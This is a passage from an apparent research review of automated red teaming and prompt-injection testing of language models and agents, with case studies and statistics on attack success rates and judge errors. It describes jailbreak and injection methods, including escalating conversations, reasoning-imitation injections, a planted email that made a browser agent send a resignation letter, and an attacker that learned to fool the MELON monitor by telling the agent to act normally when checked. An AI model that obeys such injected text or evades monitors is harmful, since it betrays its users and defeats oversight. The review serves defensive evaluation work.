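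OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo, build its technology into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for business agents, and continue the open-source project. By November, Agent Security Index listed Promptfoo as part of OpenAI. A model vendor therefore owns a tool that its customers and its competitors' customers use to test models. OpenAI's *Red teaming* guide recommends the tool to developers and says that red teaming complements other evaluations rather than replacing them.

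Dreadnode's product automates the most, because an agent plans the campaign. Otto (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* that the security company CrowdStrike announced in early November that it would buy Dreadnode. CrowdStrike didn't disclose the price, but the Wall Street Journal put it at $95 million. The deal had not closed by 9 November.

### Dreadnode's 674 attacks

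Dheekonda and colleagues tested Dreadnode's agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. A person described the objectives in ordinary language and wrote no code. The agent chose attack methods and settings, wrote Python scripts to run the attacks, monitored the runs and summarised the results. It used only a few of the more than 45 attack methods and 450 prompt transformations available to it.

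The test had 68 goals, all concerning harmful content or bias. The agent used three attack methods: a tree search, a related graph search, and Crescendo, which begins with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation. It presented the goals in five ways, including translated, encoded, as role-play and unchanged. In about three hours, it ran 674 attacks, which made 7,727 attempts in total. The results included a job advertisement in gendered language and a complete browser extension for stealing passwords.

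Dheekonda and colleagues report an attack success rate of 85 per cent, but their own breakdown suggests a lower figure. Of 674 attacks, they classify 401 as jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals, so jailbreaks and partial successes together make up 62.5 per cent. The 85 per cent matches the 573 results that the platform recorded as "findings". Of these, 152 have low severity, which is exactly the difference between the 573 findings and the 421 jailbreaks and partial successes. The reported rate therefore appears to include 152 replies that the platform labelled refusals.

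The paper also reports success rates of 96 to 100 per cent for each of the three attack methods. These rates are too high to average 85 per cent if all the figures measure the same thing. The higher figures may be the percentage of goals achieved and the lower one the percentage of attacks that succeeded, but the paper doesn't specify this.

The number 674 measures how much work the agent did, not how many weaknesses it found. The agent made about ten attacks on each goal, so many of the successes are different ways of getting the same harmful reply. Llama 4 Scout was also an easy target, with a reported success rate of 80 per cent even when the agent did not disguise the request. The same three hours of work might have produced far fewer successes against a model with stronger safety training.

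The study is also weak evidence for exploitation-based testing. The target was a model with no tools, private data or permissions, so there was nothing to exploit beyond the model itself, and success depended entirely on a judgement of its text. Kimi K2 both wrote the attacks and judged the replies, and might have misinterpreted a reply in the same way in both roles. Dheekonda and colleagues warn that automated judges can overestimate severity. Their platform lets a person correct the labels, but they don't report how many labels anyone checked.

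Nobody timed human testers on the same 68 goals, so the claim that the agent cuts the work "from weeks to hours" has no measured baseline. Dheekonda and colleagues add that a full assessment, with more attacks and kinds of harm, takes days. The study does show that one person can launch a large campaign without writing code, which makes frequent testing more practical. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that determining whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would take controlled experiments with expert testers.

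## Does automated attack find what the other tests miss?

There is good evidence that adaptive attacks break systems that have passed a fixed test. It is less clear whether programs attack better than people. Few studies have measured whether automated attacks find flaws that a code scanner or a penetration tester would miss.

### Twelve defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on 12 defences of four kinds. Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after any outside text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four add a separate filter before or after the model. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, run a check whose details are meant to be hidden from the attacker. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues reached rates above 90 per cent against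 most of the defences.

For example, MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo, but the new attacks reached 96 per cent. Against Circuit Breakers, a defence meant to stop jailbreaks, they reached 100 per cent. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence the way its developers had, and chose the attack they expected to work best, so these rates can't be used to rank the defences.

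The seven add-on defences that the researchers tested on AgentDojo can be used with any model and allow a closer comparison. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of cases in which one standard fixed attack worked. The second is the share in which a search attack succeeded within 800 queries.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% |
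| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% | 0% → 47% | 28% → 99% |
| Sandwiching | 21% → 95% | 0% → 69% | 25% → 100% |
| Protect AI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% |
| PromptGuard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% |
| MELON | 0% → 89% | 0% → 71% | 23% → 95% |

The result is clearest for GPT-5 Mini. The fixed attack never worked against it, with or without a defence, so a developer who ran only that test would have seen no problem and couldn't have told which defences helped. The search attack succeeded in 75 per cent of cases against the undefended model and in 47 per cent with Spotlighting on. The fixed attack exposed some weakness in Gemini, where it worked in 15 to 28 per cent of cases against five of the seven defences.

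PIGuard, a filter, held up best on Gemini and Llama, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74 per cent with no defence to 39 per cent. Part of the protection may therefore come from blocking harmless material.

MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. On Llama, an attacker that had no information about this design succeeded in 76 per cent of cases. When the researchers gave it full details of the design, it learned to write instructions for the agent to behave normally when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95 per cent.

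### What the attacker had

These attackers had advantages that a stranger with an email account would lack. They saw what the target did after each attempt, and when they attacked a filter, they also saw its confidence score. They had a lot of computing power, too. Nasr and colleagues think a defence doesn't offer real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours, even if few criminals would go to that trouble.

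The results are therefore a good reason not to treat any of the 12 defences as a guarantee, but they are much weaker evidence of how often users will come to harm. A success in the table means that the program eventually found an attack for that case, not that a given malicious email has a 90 per cent chance of working. PIGuard raised the median number of queries before a first success on Gemini from 13 to 46. The increase makes little difference to an attacker who can practise in private, but it could help a good deal if every failed attempt reaches a real inbox and might be noticed.

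The study also left out an important group of defences, plan-then-execute designs, in which the agent decides which tools to use before it reads any outside text, so an injection can't add a new step. Nasr and colleagues skipped these designs because their attacks would certainly have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. Still, the finding that all 12 defences failed applies to defences that let the model keep choosing its actions after it has read the attacker's text.

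The two figures in each cell are also hard to compare because the fixed attack was a single template, while the search attack could make hundreds of attempts. Some of the search attack's advantage must come from the number of attempts, and a large collection of varied fixed attacks would have closed part of the gap.

An experiment at OpenAI found that adapting to feedback helps an attacker more than repeated attempts alone. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) gave one attacking model a fixed number of queries to make a target break its standing instructions. In one condition the attempts were independent, and in the other the attacker was given the result of each attempt before writing the next. More queries helped in both conditions, but at the same number of queries the attacker with feedback succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased.

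### Do programs beat people?

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a defence and a model. The search attack succeeded in 20 of these (69 per cent), while the participants collectively succeeded in all 29.

That comparison is between one run of a program and the combined attempts of many people. If 300 people each have an independent 2 per cent chance of beating a scenario, the probability that at least one succeeds is above 99 per cent. Nasr and colleagues expect that several separate runs of the program would have improved its result considerably.

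Individual results were much closer. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two people. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The contest shows that human attackers can find weaknesses that one automated search misses, but it doesn't show that a typical expert would do better than the program.

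Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode and analysed 214,271 attempts on Crucible, the company's free website of security puzzles. In a typical puzzle, the player tries to get a language model to reveal a secret string. The study counted all of a user's attempts on one puzzle as a single success or failure. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6 per cent of the puzzles they tried, and those who used automation solved 69.5 per cent.

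Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies counted successes. If all the users in each group are pooled, as Nasr and colleagues pooled their contestants, the paper's breakdown shows that the manual group solved 28 of the 30 puzzles and the group with automation solved 29, which leaves automation with almost no advantage. Pooling favours the manual group because it was far larger, but it favoured the humans in Nasr and colleagues' study for the same reason.

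The two groups on Crucible also differed in persistence, with automated sessions averaging 472.5 attempts and manual sessions 8. Mulla and colleagues couldn't ask users how they had worked, so they inferred it from behaviour, first classifying sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. Someone who lost interest after five prompts would therefore count as a failure of the manual approach. Some of the 21.8-point gap probably reflects how hard people tried, and those who can write an attack script may also know more about the subject.

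Users chose their own puzzles and methods, too. Mulla and colleagues point out that people turn to automation when a puzzle is hard, and don't write a program for one they can solve by hand in five minutes. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but the difference partly reflects which puzzles people solved by hand.

The "automated" label was also broad, since 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation included manual sessions too. The purely automated cases had a success rate of 76.9 per cent and the mixed ones 63.1 per cent. People may have combined methods mainly when one of them wasn't working, so the lower rate doesn't mean that human help made the programs worse.

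The tasks may have suited programs better than the contest's tasks did, because a secret string is easy to recognise and trying small variations helps with many puzzles. One program got a protected database table out of a model on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. On another puzzle, a person succeeded on the 12th attempt by presenting the request as a guessing game. Mulla and colleagues recommend having people find promising ideas and using programs to try variations of them. The advice is sensible, but no one in the study was assigned to work that way.

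### An attacker trained for the job

The programs in both studies are now old. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained solely to attack other models. OpenAI used self-play, rewarding GPT-Red for successful attacks and a varied group of defending models for resisting them and finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. It could change one tool's output or a few unimportant files, test its ideas on the defender, and often see the probabilities the defender gave to each token.

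OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) compares automated attacks with human ones on scenarios from the late-2025 prompt injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for humans. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-5.5, without special training, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack, and did better when it could test its ideas on the target first.

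The announcement doesn't explain how OpenAI combined different people's attempts. It probably didn't count a scenario as beaten whenever any contestant succeeded, because by that measure even Claude Opus 4.5, the model against which attempts succeeded least often in the contest, was beaten in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 per cent). The 13 per cent figure for GPT-5.1 looks more like the result of a single human attack. OpenAI also has a reason to make its attacker look good.

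Even so, differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of the 71-point gap. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios, and it is a much stronger attacker than the general-purpose models that Nasr and colleagues used. It was reasonable in October 2025 to claim that people remain the best source of tailored attacks, but that claim now needs testing again. A fair test would give experts and GPT-Red the same information and enough time, then report both individual and pooled results.

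### Google's tests of Gemini

Developers have also used automated attackers to look for weaknesses in their own products. Google DeepMind's first successful prompt injections against Gemini in its tests were written by hand. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that manual work soon couldn't keep up with new versions of the model, and that the model's replies also varied from run to run.

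They argue that ordinary safety evaluations couldn't fill the gap. A model that never writes hateful or dangerous text may still follow an injected request to forward an email, because it treats the request as a legitimate instruction.

The automated attacks tried to steal an invented user's passport number, social security number or password reset code. Each of three attack programs developed one injected text on a set of training conversations, and the researchers then tried that text on 500 new ones. This is harder than finding a different attack for each conversation, because the same text has to work without being adapted to what the user has said. At least one of the programs still succeeded against an undefended Gemini 2.0 in more than 70 per cent of conversations in every setting. Producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

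Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. When the researchers replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92 per cent on the old model to 18 per cent on the new one. They also reran the attack programs against Gemini 2.5 itself. Text produced by a tree search extracted the passport number in 94.6 per cent of conversations through the calendar tool and 53.6 per cent through the email tool.

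Shi and colleagues say that without the second round they would have judged the new model more robust than it was. The two rounds used different tools and data, so the gap between 18 and 94.6 per cent isn't an exact measure of the value of adaptation. Google had included the email tool in the training attacks but not the calendar tool, and the protection carried over poorly to the calendar.

Adaptive attacks didn't always do better, though. Shi and colleagues tried three attack programs against eight defences on Gemini 2.0, first with attacks developed on the undefended model and then with adaptive attacks developed against each defence. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the attacks developed on the undefended model worked better. They suspect that some defences give an attacking program confusing feedback without making the model much safer. In those 8 cases, a developer who ran only the adaptive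 attack would have underestimated the danger, which replaying saved attacks would have revealed.

The same experiments led to a simple defence. After the outside text, the testers added a warning to the model not to expose private information, which reduced the tree search's success against Gemini 2.5 from 94.6 to 6.2 per cent in the calendar setting. Such a warning may also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to. The tests left out the extra safeguards in Google's products, so they don't show how often the attacks would have worked on customers.

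### OpenAI's browser agent and a vending machine

OpenAI trained an automated attacker against Atlas, a browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages on the user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker tested each attack in a simulator and received a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders can't see. In one example, the attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead.

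OpenAI says that the automated attacker used some strategies that hadn't appeared in its human red-team campaign or in outside reports. This is direct evidence that automation can find things people miss, and OpenAI responded by retraining the agent and strengthening the safeguards around it. But the post doesn't give success rates, the number of new strategies, or a comparison of the effort that went into each campaign. Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their search program found; the program succeeded by fitting familiar tricks to each defence.

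OpenAI describes one technique that an early version of GPT-Red found. The attacker writes a search result that imitates the model's private reasoning, so the model treats the attacker's plan as a conclusion it has already reached. The success rate of these attacks reached 95 per cent or more against GPT-5.1. After OpenAI trained later models on them, the rate fell below 10 per cent against GPT-5.6 Sol.

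In the most realistic test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the working machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the machine order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

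This meets the standard of exploitation-based testing because the agent actually changed prices and canceled an order. An automated attack may not have been the only way to find the problem, though. A reviewer checking the agent's permissions might have noticed that it could sell a $100 item for 50 cents. GPT-Red proved that an outsider could make the agent do this, which is a stronger reason to fix the problem.

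### Current models

Newer models resist these attacks much better than the models of 2025 did, but how much better depends heavily on the test. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports results from Shade, Gray Swan's adaptive attack tool, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. The table shows the results with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect outside text before the model acts on it. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

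| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios lost | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios lost with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 of 40 | 4.11% | 26 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |

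With thinking on and no probes, Opus 5 blocked more than 99 per cent of attempts, but attacks still succeeded in 13 scenarios. This is a far better result than Nasr and colleagues found for undefended models, where attack success rates were 75 to 100 per cent, though their program had up to 800 queries per case and attacked office tasks.

Anthropic describes its test as deliberately generous to the attacker, which could practise on the exact scenarios and try many times. But Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against earlier models and then transferred it to the new ones. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might well have done better.

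Results also vary with the kind of work. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, attacks on that model never succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen with thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

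Five months later, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in more than half of its coding scenarios. The newer model may have been weaker, but it seems at least as likely that the test had become harder. A score of zero may therefore last only until someone builds a better attacker. The same caution applies to Opus 5, whose browser agents resisted attack in all 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

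OpenAI reports that only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so this mostly shows that the model learned to resist the attacker it trained with. The success rate of indirect attacks is more relevant for an agent that reads a stranger's mail. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the average rate as 3.77 per cent for Sol, and as 3.32 per cent for Terra and 2.94 per cent for Luna, two other versions of the model.

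Anthropic tested the same models with a fixed set of 1,130 attacks that people had written for another Gray Swan contest. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 20.0 per cent of the time. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.2 and 2.0 per cent. Anthropic has an interest in the comparison, but the publicly available versions of its rivals' models may have had extra safeguards that the Claude models lacked, which would bias the comparison against Claude. The GPT-5.6 versions also ranked differently in the two companies' tests. Luna had the lowest rate in OpenAI's indirect tests, but Anthropic's fixed attacks succeeded against it within 15 attempts 43.9 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as against Sol. Either set of results alone would have given a customer incomplete information for choosing a version.

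OpenAI has used both methods on a later model, GPT-6 Astra. The model's September 2026 system card describes how OpenAI replayed jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

### The comparison that is hard to find

These studies compare adaptive attacks with fixed ones, or automated attackers with human ones, but not automated attacks with application security testing. For example, the vending machine test didn't include a code scan or a penetration test of the machine, so it can't show which of GPT-Red's findings they would have missed. Few studies run security tools, a benchmark and an automated attacker on the same product and count what each one finds.

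Some experiments address part of this question. In Zha and colleagues' study, a code scanner found none of the 19 dangerous tool combinations that analysts confirmed. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares fixed disguises with adaptive attacks on the same Claude models. The adaptive attacks did much better, and differences between judges can't explain the gap, because the same panel of five models judged every apparent success and at least four had to agree. But that study concerns replies to harmful requests, where a code scanner has nothing to examine.

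A full comparison would also need a common way to count findings. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that red teaming has no standard definition of success. Scanners report flaws, benchmarks report rates, and attack programs report successful attempts, so their results can't simply be added up.

One reasonable approach would be to group results by the change that fixes them. Suppose a code scan of the email assistant finds an outdated library and a mail server password in a configuration file. A benchmark finds that the model obeys 2 per cent of hidden instructions. An automated attacker steals the contacts in 200 different ways, all of which stop working when the developers require approval for replies. Grouped by fix, the 200 successful attacks count as one flaw, while the scan has found two. The attacker's flaw may still be the most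 serious, and neither the scan nor the benchmark would have led the developers to it.

Such a study would need to give each method a similar budget, have independent testers check the findings, and record what each method missed. For example, an attacker that can only send email may never find the password in the configuration file, however many messages it sends.

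## How far can an attack success rate be trusted?

Most evidence about attacks and defences is an attack success rate (ASR), and the same results can produce several very different rates. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually give the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests a share of attacks. Many studies count a goal as achieved if any attempt worked, so testers can raise the rate just by making more attempts.

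*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal as achieved only if all k attempts at it succeed. This rate falls as k grows, while the usual rate, which requires at least one success in k attempts, rises. The stricter measure suits questions about reliability, such as whether a criminal could sell an attack that works every time. The usual measure is the right one for an attacker who can keep sending emails until one works.

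### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose every email that a stranger sends the assistant has the same probability p of success, and no email affects the next. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is therefore

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18 per cent over ten attempts (1 − 0.98^10) and 87 per cent over a hundred (1 − 0.98^100).

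Real attempts are rarely this simple. An attacker who sees the results can make later attempts more likely to work, and a defender who notices the first few emails may block the rest. Some goals are also much harder than others. Suppose p is 4 per cent for half the goals and zero for the other half. The average is still 2 per cent, but a hundred attempts at each goal will achieve about 98 per cent of the first half and none of the second. That is 49 per cent overall, compared with 87 per cent if p were 2 per cent for every goal. For any given average, differences between goals lower the final rate, because further attempts at a goal add nothing once one has succeeded.

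In CAISI's work on AgentDojo, attacks on five selected tasks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on a single attempt. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average rose to 80 per cent. If every attack had a 57 per cent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the average would have passed 80 per cent after two attempts and been close to 100 per cent after 25. So some of the attacks must have had very little chance of succeeding, however often CAISI repeated them. One of the five tasks was to make the agent download and run a malicious program. This attack often succeeded, and it is among the most serious because the attacker can then launch other attacks from the user's computer.

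Anthropic's test of Opus 5 with thinking on fits the same pattern. In that test, 0.56 per cent of attempts succeeded. If that rate had been the same in all 40 scenarios, the formula predicts that 200 attempts at each would have produced at least one success in about 27 scenarios, but they did so in only 13.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by giving each goal its own success probability. They assume these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The formula then holds for each goal separately, but the share of goals not achieved after N attempts shrinks much more slowly, roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α is small when many goals have success probabilities close to zero. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*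 (2025) gives a similar explanation for how models' success on ordinary problems grows with repeated tries.

This lets a tester estimate a large number of attempts from a small one:

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n/N)^α.

If 100 attempts per goal give an ASR of 60 per cent and α is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 84 per cent. Treating all goals as equally hard would give 99.99 per cent. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, estimates of this kind were off by less than 2 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The estimates depend on attempts being independent, so they don't cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts.

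Repeated attempts also raise the success rates of some attack methods faster than others. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a method that makes small random changes to a prompt did worse than ADV-LLM on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A ranking based on one attempt may therefore favour the wrong method for an attacker who keeps trying.

### When the judge is wrong

An ASR also depends on a judge, either a person or a program, to decide which attempts worked. Suppose testers make 1,000 attempts, of which 20 really succeed. The judge catches 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly counts 5 per cent of the failures as successes.

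| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Real failures | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| **Total** | **67** | **933** | **1,000** |

The judge classifies about 95 per cent of the 1,000 attempts correctly, yet the reported success rate is 6.7 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent. Of the 67 reported successes, 49 are false. Failures are so much more common than successes that even a small error rate among them produces more false successes than real ones.

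Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula:

expected reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

Testers who know the judge's two error rates can calculate the true rate, which here is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 2 per cent. The result is very sensitive to the error rates. With the same 67 reports, the true rate would be 0.8 per cent if the judge flags 6 per cent of failed attacks, and 3.1 per cent if it flags 4 per cent.

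Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly marks a random 5 per cent of failed attempts as successes, it has a 92 per cent chance of marking at least one success in 50 failed attempts. With 50 attempts per goal, a model that never gave a harmful reply could therefore appear to fail on more than nine goals in ten.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge that scores it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight jailbreak methods against three small open-weight models and scored the results with three judges. One method translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Out of 150 cases, a judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted 144 successes, a trained classifier counted 94, and a language model, which rated how specific and convincing each answer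 was, counted 4. The method ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

They also asked Llama 2 each of 50 harmful questions 100 times without any jailbreak. On a single try, none of the three judges had recorded a success. After 100 tries, the refusal-phrase judge counted at least one success on every question, the classifier on 80 per cent of them and the language model on 50 per cent. An informal check by hand gave about 42 per cent. The refusal-phrase judge greatly overcounted, but much of the rise was real, so one refusal was weak evidence that the model would keep refusing.

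*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six popular judges with human labels on two datasets. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly counted 5.8 per cent of failed attacks as successes in one dataset and 3.9 per cent in the other. Even at the lower rate, it would miscount 38 of the 980 failures in the example above, about twice the number of real successes. It would probably make fewer mistakes on a run of mostly flat refusals, which are easy to recognise.

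Another judge in Mu's comparison, from JailbreakBench, was 85.5 per cent accurate on the second dataset, but more than a third of the replies it labelled as successes were failures. Accuracy is misleading here because only 73 of the 330 replies were real successes, so a judge that labelled every reply a failure would have scored 78 per cent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) concludes, more pessimistically, that judges do little better than chance. The study used 6,642 human labels, but only for replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This filter removed most plain refusals and left the hard cases. The result therefore shows that a second judge is bad at catching the first one's mistakes, not that judges get half of all replies wrong. It is also unclear how often the first judge was mistaken, because the paper counts 1,437 of the replies as harmful but gives the share as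 78 per cent, when it would be 22 per cent.

On some kinds of request in the study, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Requiring four of five judges to agree, as Franco did in the Claude experiments, will remove random errors but not errors the judges share.

Judges seem to do better when they can see what an agent did. In *SynChain* (2026), a language model judged attacks from execution records, and people who checked 100 of its decisions agreed with 96. In the other four, the model had counted a failed attack as a success. These errors largely disappear when a program can detect the harm directly, such as a planted contact's details reaching an outside server, because nobody has to interpret a reply.

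### Why two rates often can't be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the two rates must estimate things that are worth comparing. Two-year survival on a new drug, for example, should not be compared with three-year survival on the old one, even if both figures are accurate. Second, each rate must measure what it is supposed to measure.

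One comparison they cite fails the first condition. A study of Llama 2 reported that a method called generation exploitation succeeded on 89 per cent of requests, against 31 per cent for GCG, the best-known gradient-based attack. Generation exploitation varies the settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words. It got 392 replies to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while GCG got only one reply. If each reply has a 1 per cent chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98 per cent of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which method is better.

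To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests, 50 times each, to a smaller version of Llama 2 with the randomness turned up. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had reached 88 per cent on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge, and most of the others had stayed below 60 per cent. It seems reasonable to ask that any new jailbreak beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

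Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many attempts each was allowed. On the model Vicuna, a method that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. The rewriting method was allowed up to 25 replies per goal and the story method only one. When both were allowed up to five, the story method's success rate was 66 per cent and the rewriting method's was 16 per cent. The change also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

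Even with a fair budget, a high success rate is little evidence of danger if the goals are poorly chosen. The 160 requests came from the earlier study, where each was meant to break an AI company's usage policy. But some asked only how subscriptions to adult websites work or how to use dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering the ten requests about politics would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be allowed in two.

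Using the same judge for both systems isn't enough either. If attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, a judge that classifies 80 per cent of the replies from each correctly can still report different ASRs. If it catches 76 per cent of successes on the first system and wrongly flags 16 per cent of failures, it reports an ASR of 46 per cent. If it catches 90 per cent of successes on the second and wrongly flags 30 per cent of failures, it reports 60 per cent. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on it. Chouldechova and colleagues point to a published case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave ASRs of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent.

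The success rate also depends on the attacker, as PISmith's very different results against MetaSecAlign showed. Similar rates can be just as misleading. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates for indirect injections against GPT-5.6 Sol are close, at 3.77 and 3.1 per cent, but OpenAI used an automated attacker and Anthropic used a fixed set of attacks, so the similarity may well be a coincidence.

Comparisons are safest when a developer tests two versions of its own product, because it can hold the goals, budget, attacker and definition of success constant. Comparing the rates in two companies' system cards is much riskier. Even when comparing its own versions, the developer should check the judge's errors on each separately, since a new version may phrase its refusals differently.

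### What a clean result shows

A single confirmed success proves that a weakness exists, however the testers calculate their rate, but failing to find one proves much less. In the 2026 prompt injection contest, about one attempt in 200 worked against the strongest model. At that rate, a tester who made 100 independent attempts would have a 61 per cent chance of seeing none succeed.

If every attack in a test fails, the number of attempts limits how high the true success rate is likely to be. If that rate is p, the probability that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 per cent and n at 300, that is 0.99^300, or just under 5 per cent. A tester who sees no successes in 300 attempts can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 1 per cent. At that confidence level, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000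 attempts without a success.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300. If the testers drew them all from a list of emails phrased as commands, the limit covers only other emails from that list. It does not cover an attack that someone invents later, because a real attacker looks for the best attack rather than an average one.

The trials must also be independent. If the testers made 30 attempts at each of ten goals, and success depends almost entirely on the goal, they have something closer to ten trials than 300, and the limit rises from 1 per cent to about 26 per cent. Even a 1 per cent success rate may not be reassuring, because at that rate an attacker who sends another 300 emails has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

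Ordinary software has the same asymmetry, but its testers can measure part of what they have left untested. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests have run. Low coverage shows that much of the code hasn't been tried, though full coverage doesn't prove that a program is free of bugs. For example, a line that divides by the number of contacts fails only when that number is zero, so a test can run the line without finding the bug. Language models have no equally useful measure, because a model runs largely the same calculations on every input, and running them on one email is almost no evidence of how it will handle another. Counting the different sequences of tool calls an agent has made, as VeriGrey does, is a partial substitute, because it covers what the agent did but not the many ways of wording an attack.

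Bug counts are also hard to interpret, since a long list may mean that the program is bad or that the testers are diligent. The trend can be more informative than the total. If a team tests a stable program at a steady pace and finds fewer new bugs each week, it is probably running out of bugs that its methods can find. Testers of AI systems can look for the same slowdown if they count distinct weaknesses rather than rewordings of one attack. The 2026 contest showed no slowdown in successful attempts.

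### Models that recognise a test

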